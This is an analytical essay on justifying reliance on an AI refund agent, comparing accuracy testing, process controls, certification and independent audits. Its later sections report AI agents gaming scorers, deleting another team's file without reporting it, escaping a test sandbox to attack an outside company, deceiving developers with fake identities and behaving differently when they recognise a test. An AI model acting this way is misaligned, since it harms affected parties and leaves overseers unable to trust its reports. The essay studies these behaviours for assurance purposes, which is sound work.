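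One such difference may be smiling. The study found that criminals had more curved upper lips and a narrower angle between the nose and the corners of the mouth. A smile straightens the lip and widens the angle, so Calling Bullshit's *Criminal machine learning* suggests that the network was mostly detecting smiles. Wu and Zhang replied that they had controlled for smiling and that their Chinese colleagues noticed only that the non-criminals looked somewhat more relaxed. But that difference would also help a network tell the two sets of photographs apart. They conceded that they had not controlled for social class, and that treating court convictions as the truth was "a serious oversight".

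They had taken some precautions. They used only men, matched for race and broad age range, and added noise to the images to hide traces of particular cameras. They also retrained the classifiers on randomly assigned labels, and accuracy fell to 48%. This was meant to show that the classifiers had not just memorised a small sample. It can't rule out the problem with the sources, because shuffling the labels also breaks the link between label and source, so a network that recognised only where a photograph came from would have failed in the same way.

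Durán argues that the project had technical indicators but lacked scientific ones. It used no theory of crime, and the team should have included psychologists and legal experts. Bowyer and colleagues describe a problem such experts might have raised. If someone is photographed before thinking of committing a crime, while planning it, after committing it, in prison and after release, any choice of which photographs to label "criminal" assumes either something absurd about how faces change or that some people are born criminals. What counts as a crime also varies between places and over time.

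Durán concludes that even very accurate predictions don't justify belief if they lack this scientific basis. The case supports a narrower conclusion, because the network was accurate at separating two collections of photographs, and Wu and Zhang never measured how well it detected criminals among men photographed in the same way. The study lacked evidence that the network could detect criminals accurately, as well as sound science, and better science would have helped partly by leading to a better test. The retailer could repeat the mistake by taking genuine test claims from its own archive and fraudulent ones from a supplier's file. An agent might then classify all 300 correctly by recognising the file format.

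### From reliable processes to process controls

Reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Here that process is the agent's handling of a claim, together with whatever a person does to interpret the answer. Code reviews and audits are not part of it, though they may make the agent more reliable, as when a second engineer corrects a refund rule, or provide evidence that it already is. The retailer is therefore not justified in believing its agent's decisions merely because its reviews and audits are sound.

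Two agents could have identical development records and audit certificates, yet one could be wrong on 1% of claims and the other on 20%. A reliabilist would say that beliefs based on the first agent are better justified, although nobody could tell from the records which agent was more accurate. So on this theory, controls can't be an alternative to accuracy as a ground for belief. Ferrario and colleagues say that indicators provide "defeasible evidence" of reliability, meaning evidence that later findings can overturn.

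Durán's own chapter is less clear. It describes indicators as having a "reliability-conferring property" but does not say what that property is or how to weigh conflicting indicators. The engineers' Bayesian methods show how many test cases a stated belief about development is worth, and computational reliabilism has no equivalent calculation. Durán also says that technical performance is "undoubtedly required for justification", although it is not sufficient. A company that cited the theory to excuse missing performance results would be misreading it, since it requires both performance and good practice.

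Durán's best reply is that reliability is better defined as a propensity than as a track record, which is a list of past results. A propensity is a tendency to give the right result across a suitable range of cases, if and when they arise. A new smoke alarm has such a propensity before there has been any fire. On this view, the agent's 300 clean tests are evidence of its reliability, just as its design and development records are, rather than the reliability itself. This is especially helpful for frauds that nobody has tried yet. The agent has no track record on them, but it already has some tendency to handle them well or badly, and knowing how it checks photographs might help an assessor predict which.

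The reply gives tests and controls the same kind of role, but it doesn't make them equally good evidence. People can trust the design of a smoke alarm because engineers understand how smoke triggers it and have tested many similar alarms. Nobody has a comparably good theory of how code review affects a language model's response to a new kind of fraud. Under the propensity view, controls can count as evidence before results exist, but someone still has to show that these particular controls are associated with accurate decisions.

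Even a justified belief may not be enough to act on. Durán and Jongsma give the example of an algorithm that detects a raised risk of infection in a premature baby. Doctors could all accept the prediction and still disagree about what to do, with some giving antibiotics at once and others waiting for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Durán and Jongsma therefore want people to deliberate before acting on a reliable output. An autonomous agent acts without this deliberation, so whoever authorises it has to settle such questions in advance.

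### Which process is being assessed?

A single decision is either right or wrong, so only a type of decision can have a success rate. But any decision belongs to many types. PhilPapers' *The generality problem for reliabilism* gives the example of someone who believes they are looking at a computer. The belief comes from visual perception, from visual perception in good conditions, and from visual perception in good conditions at that exact place and time. These types can have different success rates. Conee and Feldman, in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, therefore insist that a reliabilist must say clearly which processes the theory is about. Olsson quotes them as saying that without a principled way of choosing, the theory is "radically incomplete".

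This problem arises in practice with AI agents. Suppose the retailer's agent has decided 900 bedding claims, 99% of them correctly, and 100 phone claims, 70% of them correctly. Its overall success rate is 96.1%, but the 70% figure is more useful for judging the next phone claim. The company could keep narrowing the type, to phone claims with blurred photographs that the current model handles under the current prompt, until only two or even no past cases remain.

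In *Algorithm and Parameters*, Lyons proposes to identify a process by its complete algorithm and the values of every parameter that affects how it runs. Lyons was writing about human cognition, where nobody can yet write the algorithm down, but a company can at least record its agent's model version, prompt, tools and settings. However, on a strict reading of the proposal, each model update creates a new process with no track record.

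The retailer can define the conditions the agent will operate under before counting any results, and claim reliability only under those conditions. Durán accepts that a system may be reliable only under certain conditions. IBM's cancer adviser, Watson for Oncology, had success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to local doctors' best diagnoses.

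This helps with test results more than with outside indicators. The company can sort its test claims by product and photograph quality, but a certificate for its development methods covers everything it develops, so it is evidence about a very broad type of process. The finance director may want to know about something narrower, such as claims with blurred photographs of phones.

### Rare errors with serious consequences

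*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) reports and answers another objection, which the philosopher Paul Humphreys raised in a 2020 talk. Humphreys argued that some errors are too rare to change a system's success rate noticeably but so egregious that people should stop calling the system reliable. For example, a face-recognition system that has always identified the right suspects might place an innocent person at the scene of a crime. Its success rate would barely change, but a court would have good reason to stop relying on it.

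Durán's real-world example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after launch, Ariane 5's horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the software's 16-bit format, and the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself. The software's success on Ariane 4 was weak evidence that it would work on a rocket that flew differently.

Durán agrees that such errors are a serious challenge, but denies that a single one always defeats a claim to reliability. The right response depends on where the error came from.

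| Source of the error | Example | Durán's response |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | A one-off arithmetic fault | Run the algorithm again under similar conditions, and treat the error as systematic if it recurs |
| An indicator that holds only in some conditions | A face-recognition system encounters people in surgical masks | Suspend the claim until the old conditions return or someone adapts the system |
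| An incorrect indicator | Facial measurements used as signs of criminality | Replace it with an indicator that has better support |
| A missing indicator | A system flags a patient for drug misuse because it counts her pets' prescriptions as hers | Have the relevant community scrutinise the output and, if necessary, override the earlier assessment |

Rerunning the algorithm works better for conventional software than for a language-model agent, which may give different answers to the same claim. Suppose a certain kind of claim leads the agent to make a wrong payment in one run out of twenty. A second run would repeat the error only 5% of the time, so the error would usually look like bad luck. Yet over 10,000 such claims, the agent would make about 500 wrong payments.

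The remaining responses mostly apply after an error has exposed a weakness. Before the launch of Ariane 5, the software's record of successful flights probably looked like a good indicator. Durán can say afterwards that it was the wrong one, and can say the same after any other failure. This preserves the theory but gives little help to someone who has to choose indicators in advance.

But Humphreys's standard seems too strict. A clerk who made one terrible mistake in thirty years would no longer count as reliable, and Durán reasonably asks whether Humphreys is demanding certainty. It may be simpler to consider the frequency and severity of errors separately. An agent can be right on 99.9% of claims and still be unsuitable for £5,000 payments, because the reliability it needs depends on the cost of an error.

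### Reasons that a person can give

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, build this dependence on the stakes into computational reliabilism. They borrow a well-known example in which a driver who wants to make a deposit on Friday sees a long queue at the bank and decides to come back on Saturday, remembering that the bank opens then. If little depends on the deposit, memory seems good enough for the driver to know that the bank will be open. If missing the deposit would be disastrous, the driver apparently needs to check. Schmidt and Blatt argue that the success rate a system needs to count as reliable should likewise rise with the moral stakes.

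The retailer can apply the idea without settling whether stakes affect what anyone knows, which some philosophers deny. If a human check costs £2 per claim and catches every error, skipping it makes financial sense only when the agent's error rate multiplied by the cost of an error is less than £2. The rate must therefore be below 10% for errors that cost £20 and below 0.04% for errors that cost £5,000. The 300 clean tests support a rate below about 1%, which is enough to justify skipping the check for the small refunds but far from enough for the large ones.

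Schmidt and Blatt also argue that reliability depends on who uses the system. Their example is KIARA, a German project to develop rescue robots for hazards such as dirty bombs. If the robot's screen labels an object "door, 100%", an inexperienced operator may take the label as certain, while a developer who knows the system's limits would be more careful. The robot's radiation map is designed for solid sources, so a police officer who doesn't know this could draw false conclusions from it in a contaminated laboratory, even if it is working as designed. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one person and an unreliable one for another. Schmidt and Blatt allow that it may make sense to assess the machine alone when decisions are fully automated. With the refund agent, the finance director's general belief that the agent is fit to decide claims still needs justifying.

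The director also needs reasons for that belief. A director who authorises payments with other people's money can hardly tell the board that the agent simply is reliable. A strict reliabilist might answer that this confuses having a justified belief with being able to show that one has it. That is a fair point about the experienced clerk, who could be justified without being able to say why, but the director has to answer to others for authorising the agent. Schmidt and Blatt add that an earlier version of computational reliabilism already required people to give reasons for thinking a process reliable.

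Few people could assemble those reasons alone, since hundreds of developers may have contributed to the software in a robot like KIARA's. Schmidt and Blatt therefore propose an institutional division of labour, in which certifiers assess systems against recognised standards and everyone else relies on their testimony. Developers would have to give the certifiers a "construction model" that describes the main design choices and components, how the components interact, what problems the developers expect and how they have addressed them. On this account, most people would need documentation and outside assessment to rely on a system responsibly.

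The proposal shifts the question of reliability to the certifiers, much as an explanation tool shifts it to a second algorithm. By reliabilism's standard, the director's belief in a certificate is justified only if certifiers are usually right about which systems work. Schmidt and Blatt think people in liberal democracies will mostly be justified in believing certifiers, because expert groups and a free public can expose misconduct, but they give no figures on how often certified systems perform as promised. They also say certifiers should sometimes go beyond documents and use something like clinical trials. To test the refund agent this way, a certifier would need a sample of claims with known right answers, probably much larger than the retailer's 300.

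## The case for demanding demonstrated accuracy

To rely on certifiers, people need to know how often the certifiers are right. People who demand demonstrated accuracy apply the same test to code reviews, governance committees and every other process control. Most of them see some value in good practice, but they hold that a control supports confidence in a system only as far as evidence shows that systems with that control perform better. If a system built with good practice performs poorly, they think people should judge it by its results.

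### Results before explanations

The philosopher Alex John London makes this kind of argument about medicine. London says the central concern should be how accurate a system is compared with the available alternatives, including human doctors. Some critics want doctors to avoid systems that cannot explain their diagnoses, but London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice".

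Most of the support comes from the history of medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies mood. Some treatments did harm despite a convincing rationale. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue made cancer less likely to return, until trials showed the theory was false. London concludes that where people understand causes poorly, testing whether something works matters more than explaining why it should.

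London criticizes the demand for explanation, but drug development makes it plausible to extend the argument to process controls. By the time a drug reaches phase III, the last large trials before approval, its developers have spent years on laboratory work and smaller trials under close regulation. By London's figures, about half of the drugs that enter phase III still fail, and about nine in ten of those that enter development never win approval. The earlier work raises the odds of success from roughly one in ten to nearer one in two. But part of that improvement comes from the results of the smaller trials, and doctors still wouldn't prescribe the drug without the final test.

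The demand for accuracy can be easier to meet when a system is compared with its alternatives. Suppose the retailer's clerks decide 4% of refund claims wrongly. By the 3/n arithmetic, about 75 cases without an error would show with 95% confidence that the agent does better, and the retailer already has 300. If those cases resemble future claims, keeping the clerks until the governance paperwork is finished would mean about three extra wrong decisions per hundred claims. The retailer would need to measure the clerks' error rate as carefully as the agent's and check that the agent's errors are not much more expensive than theirs.

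London also wants regulators to restrict each system to the decisions for which it has been validated. A well-known model of pneumonia deaths shows why. It ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than the general population, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care and the extra treatment saved them. The model was right about who died under normal care, but it would have been dangerous to use it to decide who could safely go without that care. The refund agent could have a similar problem if its test treated the clerks' past decisions as the right answers. A good result would then show that the agent could predict what clerks do, but not that it could tell which customers were honest.

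This example also supports the case for process controls. A higher accuracy score on the same hospital records would not have exposed the problem, since the prediction was accurate on those records. Someone with medical knowledge had to inspect what the model had learned and notice that it was odd. This inspection was a process control, and it showed what kind of accuracy needed to be measured.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) object on different grounds in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*. They argue that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, and that this preference alone gives designers a reason to favour interpretability. This is a fair point about advisory systems, because a diagnosis doesn't help patients if doctors ignore it. It has much less force for an agent that pays refunds by itself, because no clerk decides whether to accept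 its answer.

### Evidence about the product

The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) makes an engineering version of the demand, asking developers for explicit claims, evidence and expertise. A claim should state which property a system has, how dependably it has that property, and under what assumptions about its surroundings. Some properties can need to be far more dependable than others. A railway might tolerate a signal that wrongly shows "stop" once in 10,000 hours, which only delays trains, but a wrong "go" only once in 100 million hours. The retailer could likewise accept one rate for wrongful refusals and insist on a much lower one for leaks of customers' data.

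The evidence takes the form of a "dependability case", an argument that independent people can check, showing that the system has the claimed properties. As a rule of thumb, the committee thought reviewing the case should cost no more than a tenth as much as building it.

The committee compared software with manufacturing to explain why it would not accept a good process in place of direct evidence. A factory that makes thousands of identical bolts can test a sample to learn how good its process is, then draw conclusions about the bolts it didn't test. Software developers rarely make the same thing twice, so they can infer little about one program from evidence about another. The committee accepted that better processes can lead to better software, but judged the correlation too weak to count as evidence of dependability. It warned that even an organisation with the very best process "can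 produce seriously flawed software".

A supplier's refund agents are not identical like bolts from a factory, so the quality of the last agent is weak evidence about this one. But one agent makes thousands of similar decisions, so the retailer can check a random sample to estimate how accurate the rest are, as long as conditions stay stable. The statistical reasoning that the committee rejected for software development therefore suits the agent's output quite well.

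The National Research Council committee also criticized DO-178, the aviation safety standard, because it can encourage producers to follow the prescribed steps and then claim the required dependability without direct evidence that the product has it. Some certification schemes imply that their most demanding processes give confidence in fewer than one failure in a billion hours, but the committee found "no scientific basis" for such claims. The later theory of fault-freeness is one attempt to provide that basis, though it does not do so for a refund agent.

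The committee regarded testing as indispensable but very rarely sufficient for high dependability, and wanted analysis of the software itself to fill the gap. The landing of an Airbus A320 in Warsaw in 1993 illustrates the danger of testing against the wrong standard. The software blocked reverse thrust unless both landing gears were under compression, which was supposed to show that the aircraft was on the ground. The aircraft aquaplaned for nine seconds before reverse thrust became available, then overran the runway and hit an embankment. The software had met its specification but failed the requirement that mattered, which was to block reverse thrust only in the air.

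London would accept an opaque system that has passed careful trials, but the committee also wanted analysis, and nobody can yet analyse a large language model the way engineers analyse a small control program. The committee advised lowering expectations or simplifying the system in such cases. It expected convincing evidence only for small components, together with an argument that the rest of the system cannot interfere with them. In the refund case, a developer would have to show that the £50 payment cap works and that the agent cannot get around it, for example by issuing two £50 refunds for the same order.

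### What an indicator is worth

Bayes' theorem makes precise the idea that an indicator is only as useful as its link to results. For example, learning that an agent has an audit certificate multiplies the odds that it is good by the likelihood ratio, which is the share of good agents that have a certificate divided by the share of bad agents that do.

Suppose the retailer initially thinks an agent is equally likely to be good or bad. If 90% of good agents and 10% of bad ones have certificates, the ratio is 9, and a certificate raises the probability that the agent is good from 50% to 90%. If 90% of good agents and 80% of bad ones have certificates, the ratio is 1.125, and the probability rises only to 53%. The certificate looks the same in both cases, and the auditor may have worked equally hard.

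The 300 clean tests have a likelihood ratio too. An agent that errs once in 1,000 claims would pass all 300 about 74% of the time, and one that errs once in 50 would do so 0.2% of the time. The tests therefore favour the first agent over the second by a factor of more than 300, which few certificates could match. But an agent that errs once in 200 claims would pass 22% of the time, so the tests favour the first agent over this one by a factor of only about 3.3, and a certificate with a ratio of 9 would be better evidence.

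So the premise does not imply that tests always outweigh process evidence. When the difference between an acceptable and an unacceptable agent is small, an indicator strongly linked to results could outweigh a few hundred test cases. But it is hard to know how strong the link is. The ratio for the tests follows from arithmetic if the test claims are independent and representative. The ratio for the certificate has to come from measuring the accuracy of many agents with and without a certificate, so someone has to demonstrate accuracy at some point, even if it isn't this retailer.

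### A regulator's trial of appraising companies

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ran the most direct regulatory trial of judging software by its maker. Companies update medical software far more often than they redesign physical devices, so the agency wondered whether it could review each product less if it knew the company was good. It launched a pilot in July 2017 and reported the results in *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022).

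FDA staff conducted "excellence appraisals" of the nine participating companies, covering matters such as leadership, risk management, control of changes and testing. The agency collected 250 performance indicators and metrics from the appraisals, a public workshop, comments and published literature. It sorted the ones in common use into nine categories: complaints, data quality, defects, device activations and user adherence, regression testing (re-running old tests after a change), releases, rollbacks (returns to an earlier version), services and security.

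The agency then created mock applications that replaced some of the usual documents with information from an appraisal, and compared them with ordinary reviews. It started with products it had already reviewed, then used new submissions from volunteers, all of which still went through the normal process. Reviewers could work with either a bare statement that a company had precertification or a detailed report to study alongside the device. Medium-length summaries were the least useful and left reviewers with more questions than answers.

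The FDA's main finding was that appraising the organisation would not be enough to replace reviews of a device's own clinical performance and cybersecurity "for all moderate-risk devices". This wording leaves open whether an appraisal might be enough for some of them. Even for low-risk devices, the FDA thought more work was needed before it could identify any for which an appraisal alone would be enough. It thought appraisals could shorten reviews, because information about how a company develops software can apply to several of its products. Reviewers could then concentrate on what an appraisal can't reveal, mainly clinical data and security.

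This supports the demand for product evidence, though less firmly than the headline finding suggests. The pilot covered few devices. It was limited to nine companies because American law requires special approval before an agency collects the same information from ten or more. The agency could not compel the companies to provide extra information, and it struggled to standardize what they volunteered. It also chose not to set criteria in advance for the early appraisals, and later admitted that the results were too vague to properly inform regulatory decisions, so better appraisals might have been more informative.

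The pilot also did not test the agency's central premise that consistent, rigorous use of suitable processes results in safe and effective software. The mock reviews were meant to show whether reviewers had enough information to make a decision. To test the premise, the agency would have had to check whether companies with better appraisals later harmed fewer patients.

FDA staff learned more from indicators of whether a company's processes were working than from its written procedures alone, which helps the case for using process evidence. At the lowest level of maturity they described, a company could show that it followed its documented procedures. A more mature company could show that it used its indicators to support the safety of its devices, and the most mature could point to particular occasions when an indicator had led it to improve a process or a device. The retailer's supplier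 would reach the highest level with a record showing that wrong refunds rose in March, that the supplier traced them to a prompt change, and that they fell again after a fix, though this would also be partly a record of accuracy.

### Hospitals, software companies and the 737 MAX

Hospital accreditation allows a larger test, because there are thousands of hospitals and researchers can count deaths. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared hospitals accredited by independent bodies with hospitals inspected by state agencies, using the records of more than four million patients aged 65 or over. Among patients with common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. For common operations, the figure was 2.4% in both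 groups. The readmission rate for medical conditions was slightly lower at accredited hospitals, at 22.4% against 23.2%.

State agencies had inspected the comparison hospitals, so these figures measure the benefit of one kind of inspection over another, and some basic level of inspection may still matter a great deal. The two groups may also have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Still, a patient choosing between two hospitals would learn very little from the accreditation certificate, since its likelihood ratio, the measure used in the earlier calculation, is probably close to 1.

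Process looks more useful in software. *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort in Software Product Development* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000) studied 30 products from one large company. It rated their development with the Capability Maturity Model, a five-level scale of how systematically an organisation manages its work, and found that products developed with more mature processes tended to be of higher quality. This is consistent with the view of the National Academies committee, which accepted that better processes can produce better software on average. But a real correlation across 30 products can still leave wide uncertainty about the quality of another product, and products from a single company may not be a good guide to those of other companies.

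The Boeing 737 MAX was dangerous even though it had passed an elaborate approval process. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Each time, a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a single sensor gave faulty readings. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, had certified the aircraft under a system that lets a manufacturer's employees do much of the checking on the regulator's behalf. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, and the FAA did not fully understand how it worked. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise and counter a malfunction within seconds.

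MCAS did what its designers had specified, so this was the same kind of failure as Warsaw. The National Research Council committee had written in 2007 that if a safety claim depends on pilots behaving in a certain way, the pilots are part of the system and the analysis should include the probability of human error. Relying on test results instead would not necessarily have been enough, because ordinary test flights might never have included a faulty sensor. A more direct test would have put ordinary crews in a simulator, fed MCAS a false reading and timed their responses.

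The case is therefore strongest against paperwork that rests on an untested assumption, and against delegation that leaves the regulator unable to notice that assumption. It is weaker against process evidence in general, since similar certification methods have also produced very safe airliners.

### One company, different models

An AI company's models can behave very differently from one another, even though the company may have a single safety policy and a single reputation. In December 2026, the security firm Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, either by finding a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system instead of doing the job properly or by crossing a boundary they should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free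 up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

| Developer | Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
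| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A supplier check that looks only at the company can't detect differences between its models. Suppose the retailer approved Google as a supplier after good experience with Gemini 4 Neon, then switched to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Flash would cheat nearly eight times as often on these tasks, although everything the retailer had checked about Google would still be true. Even the two Gemini 4 models in the table differ, with one cheating more than twice as often as the other.

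Someone who had to choose a model without seeing test results would still do better by knowing the developer than by choosing at random. According to Faisal, the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Process evidence about a particular model may also be useful. Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to an earlier generation, and Google may have trained or checked it differently. If so, a record of what Google did for each model might have predicted the gap.

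However, newer models are not always safer. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes simulated cybersecurity tests in which OpenAI's new model attacked outside targets without permission, for example by creating fake identities to deceive software developers. The model did this more often than two of OpenAI's earlier models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity, so the tests measured what the model attempts rather than what a customer would see.

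A company can also do well on one hazard and badly on another, so a general judgment about how careful it is can't predict both. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Such attacks could matter as much as cheating for a refund agent that opens customers' emails.

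### How accuracy figures mislead

Defenders of process evidence can reply that test scores are also only indicators, and sometimes poor ones. Gray Swan's figures are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1%, for example, has a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Running a scenario five times gives researchers more information about that scenario, but it doesn't show how the agent would behave in situations the test leaves out.

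Cheating can also make the score unreliable. NIST, the American standards agency, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a test task using information it would not have in the realistic setting. A simple score would count this as a success. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Faisal writes that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

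Evaluators can search records of agents' actions for cheating, but they won't find all of it. AISI used a language model to read each agent's reasoning and actions, refined this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and checked it against examples of cheating that people had identified. AISI still treats its cheating rates as lower bounds. NIST had people confirm each case it reported, and it also warns that it may have missed others. If the retailer's 300 clean results come from an automatic scorer and nobody has read the records, some of them may involve undetected cheating.

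Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses this "eval-awareness" together with external validity, which is whether test results carry over to real use. The company combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment, and with audits in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. The retailer should therefore make test claims look exactly like live ones, or sample live decisions without marking them as a test.

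The mix of test cases can change which agent looks best. Suppose one agent is right on 99% of bedding claims and 80% of phone claims, while another is right on 95% of both. If 90% of test claims concern bedding and the rest concern phones, the first agent scores higher, at 97.1% to 95%. If live claims are split evenly between the two, it scores lower, at 89.5% to 95%. Pan and colleagues recommend variance component analysis to check whether an apparent difference between agents is really an interaction between agents and tasks. The test of the face classifier is an extreme case of measuring the wrong thing, because the classifier had separated police photographs from internet photographs.

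Two agents with the same average accuracy can also fail in different ways. Rabanser and colleagues turn their repeated runs into a consistency score. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², which is 1 when it always succeeds or always fails and 0 when it succeeds half the time. For example, one agent might always be right on 90% of claims and always wrong on the other 10%, while another has a 90% chance of being right each time it judges any claim. Both are 90% accurate, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second 0.64.

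A fraudster gains nothing by resubmitting a false claim that the first agent has refused. The second agent wrongly pays one false claim in ten, so someone who submits the same false claim five times has a 41% chance of getting the money at least once. The first agent is also easier to manage, because the company can learn which claims it gets wrong and send them to a clerk. But consistency can't replace accuracy, since an agent that is wrong every time also scores 1 for consistency.

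Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness to faults by dividing an agent's accuracy when something breaks by its accuracy in normal conditions. An agent that normally gets 98% of claims right, but only 70% when the order database fails to respond, would score about 0.71. For systems that act on the outside world, Pan and colleagues add recoverability and governability to the properties to assess.

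People who demand demonstrated accuracy can accept all of these criticisms, because better measurement would remedy each one. But a score alone doesn't show whether the measurement was good. Before relying on "300 claims, no errors", the finance director needs to know who chose the claims, whether the agent could have seen the answers, whether anyone read the records, and whether the tested version is the one now paying refunds. Those are all facts about process. The National Research Council committee acknowledged this when it wrote that a dependability case will inevitably appeal to the development process, for instance to show that the software in use is the software that was tested. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, and anyone who relies on its 8.0% figure for Gemini 4 Neon also relies on that control.

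The process evidence needed to support accuracy figures is much narrower and easier to check than a general verdict that a company is excellent. A person with access to the test files and deployment logs could check most of it in a few days. The retailer usually has no access to its supplier's files and logs, so it has to trust the supplier or find someone who can examine them.

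## The case for independently audited organisations

A supplier will rarely open its test files and deployment logs to every retailer that asks, because these contain trade secrets and other customers' data. But it might open them to one auditor whose conclusions all the retailers can read. People who favour this arrangement accept that a company's own assurances are weak evidence for outsiders. They think process controls can still justify relying on the company's AI if an independent auditor has checked that the controls exist and work.

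The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman made an early proposal of this kind in *Bridging the Gap Between Ethics and Practice* (2020). It combined sound engineering within teams, a safety culture within organisations, and independent oversight by outside bodies such as accounting firms, insurers and regulators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a more detailed plan for the companies that build the most capable models. Auditors would verify these companies' safety and security claims, using non-public information, and compare their practices with relevant standards. Some of the plan's 48 authors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, so they have experience of such work and a stake in the plan.

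### Why audit the organisation as well as the model

Brundage and colleagues don't think publishing more information would be enough. Many details that bear on safety are legitimately confidential, and it takes an expert to interpret them. Companies rarely disclose the exact conditions of a test, or whether someone softened or withheld a bad result. The retailer's supplier could truthfully announce 300 tests without an error and leave out an earlier batch of 100 that went badly.

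Testing the model would not be enough either. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which someone judges the whole system from one component. In their view, risk comes from how software, computing hardware and governance interact. Suppose the refund agent passes every test, but any of forty engineers can change its live instructions without a second person's approval. A list of who can edit the instructions would reveal that weakness, but testing the agent on more claims would not.

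This argument supports adding evidence about the organisation while still testing the product. The FDA's precertification pilot and the differences in cheating between one company's models suggest that a good opinion of a company is weak evidence of how a particular product performs. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Unintended behaviour includes unreliable performance, so wrong refunds would count.

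Auditors might need to interview staff and study the model's internals, how the company trained it and allocates computing power, and records of the company's safety decisions. The more confidence an audit is supposed to give, the more access the auditors need. To protect its secrets, a company could show the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. It could also have an AI system summarise material that no outsider may read, although the auditors would then need a reason to rely on the summary.

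Audit findings can become misleading within days, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to come with the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when one stops being true. A certificate for the refund agent might name the model version, the instructions and the £50 cap, and would lapse if the supplier changed any of them.

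### Four levels of assurance

Two audits with the same verdict can deserve different amounts of confidence, depending on how much the auditors checked for themselves. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference.

| Level | Status in January 2026 | What a reader could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The peak of current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI | A particular system has certain properties, provided that the company's information is right |
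| AAL-2 | A near-term goal for the most advanced companies | The auditors also looked at risks across the company, and depended less on its statements |
| AAL-3 | Not yet feasible | The auditors examined the full range of systems, processes and risks and took little for granted |
| AAL-4 | Not yet feasible | The company did not deceive the auditors about anything that matters to their findings |

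The level indicates how much confidence readers should have in the audit's findings, not how safe the company is. An AAL-2 audit could find that a company's practices were terrible, and readers should be more confident in that finding than in the same finding at AAL-1.

In the refund case, an auditor at the lowest level might run the agent on some claims and accept the supplier's account of how its engineers built it. A more demanding auditor would draw claims from the live database, interview the review team and compare the agent's logs with the bank's payment records. At the highest level, the auditor would have to rule out that the supplier had provided a specially well-behaved version of the agent for the audit. Nobody can yet do the equivalent at a frontier AI company, so every current audit of one depends partly on the company's honesty.

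### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and their developers, offers the best evidence of how current practice compares with this plan. In 2026 it reviewed several reports in which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, argued that its models posed little risk of catastrophe. The terms of access and publication changed from one review to the next.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR later explained that it had seen five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version. It also saw a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic then revised the report, and METR also reviewed the new version and described how its two reviews differed.

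In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development was very low. METR again had access to some non-public material, but it did not review whether that material was rightly left out of Anthropic's report. It agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this.

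That evidence included a survey about how people used the model. METR criticised its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it fully. On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

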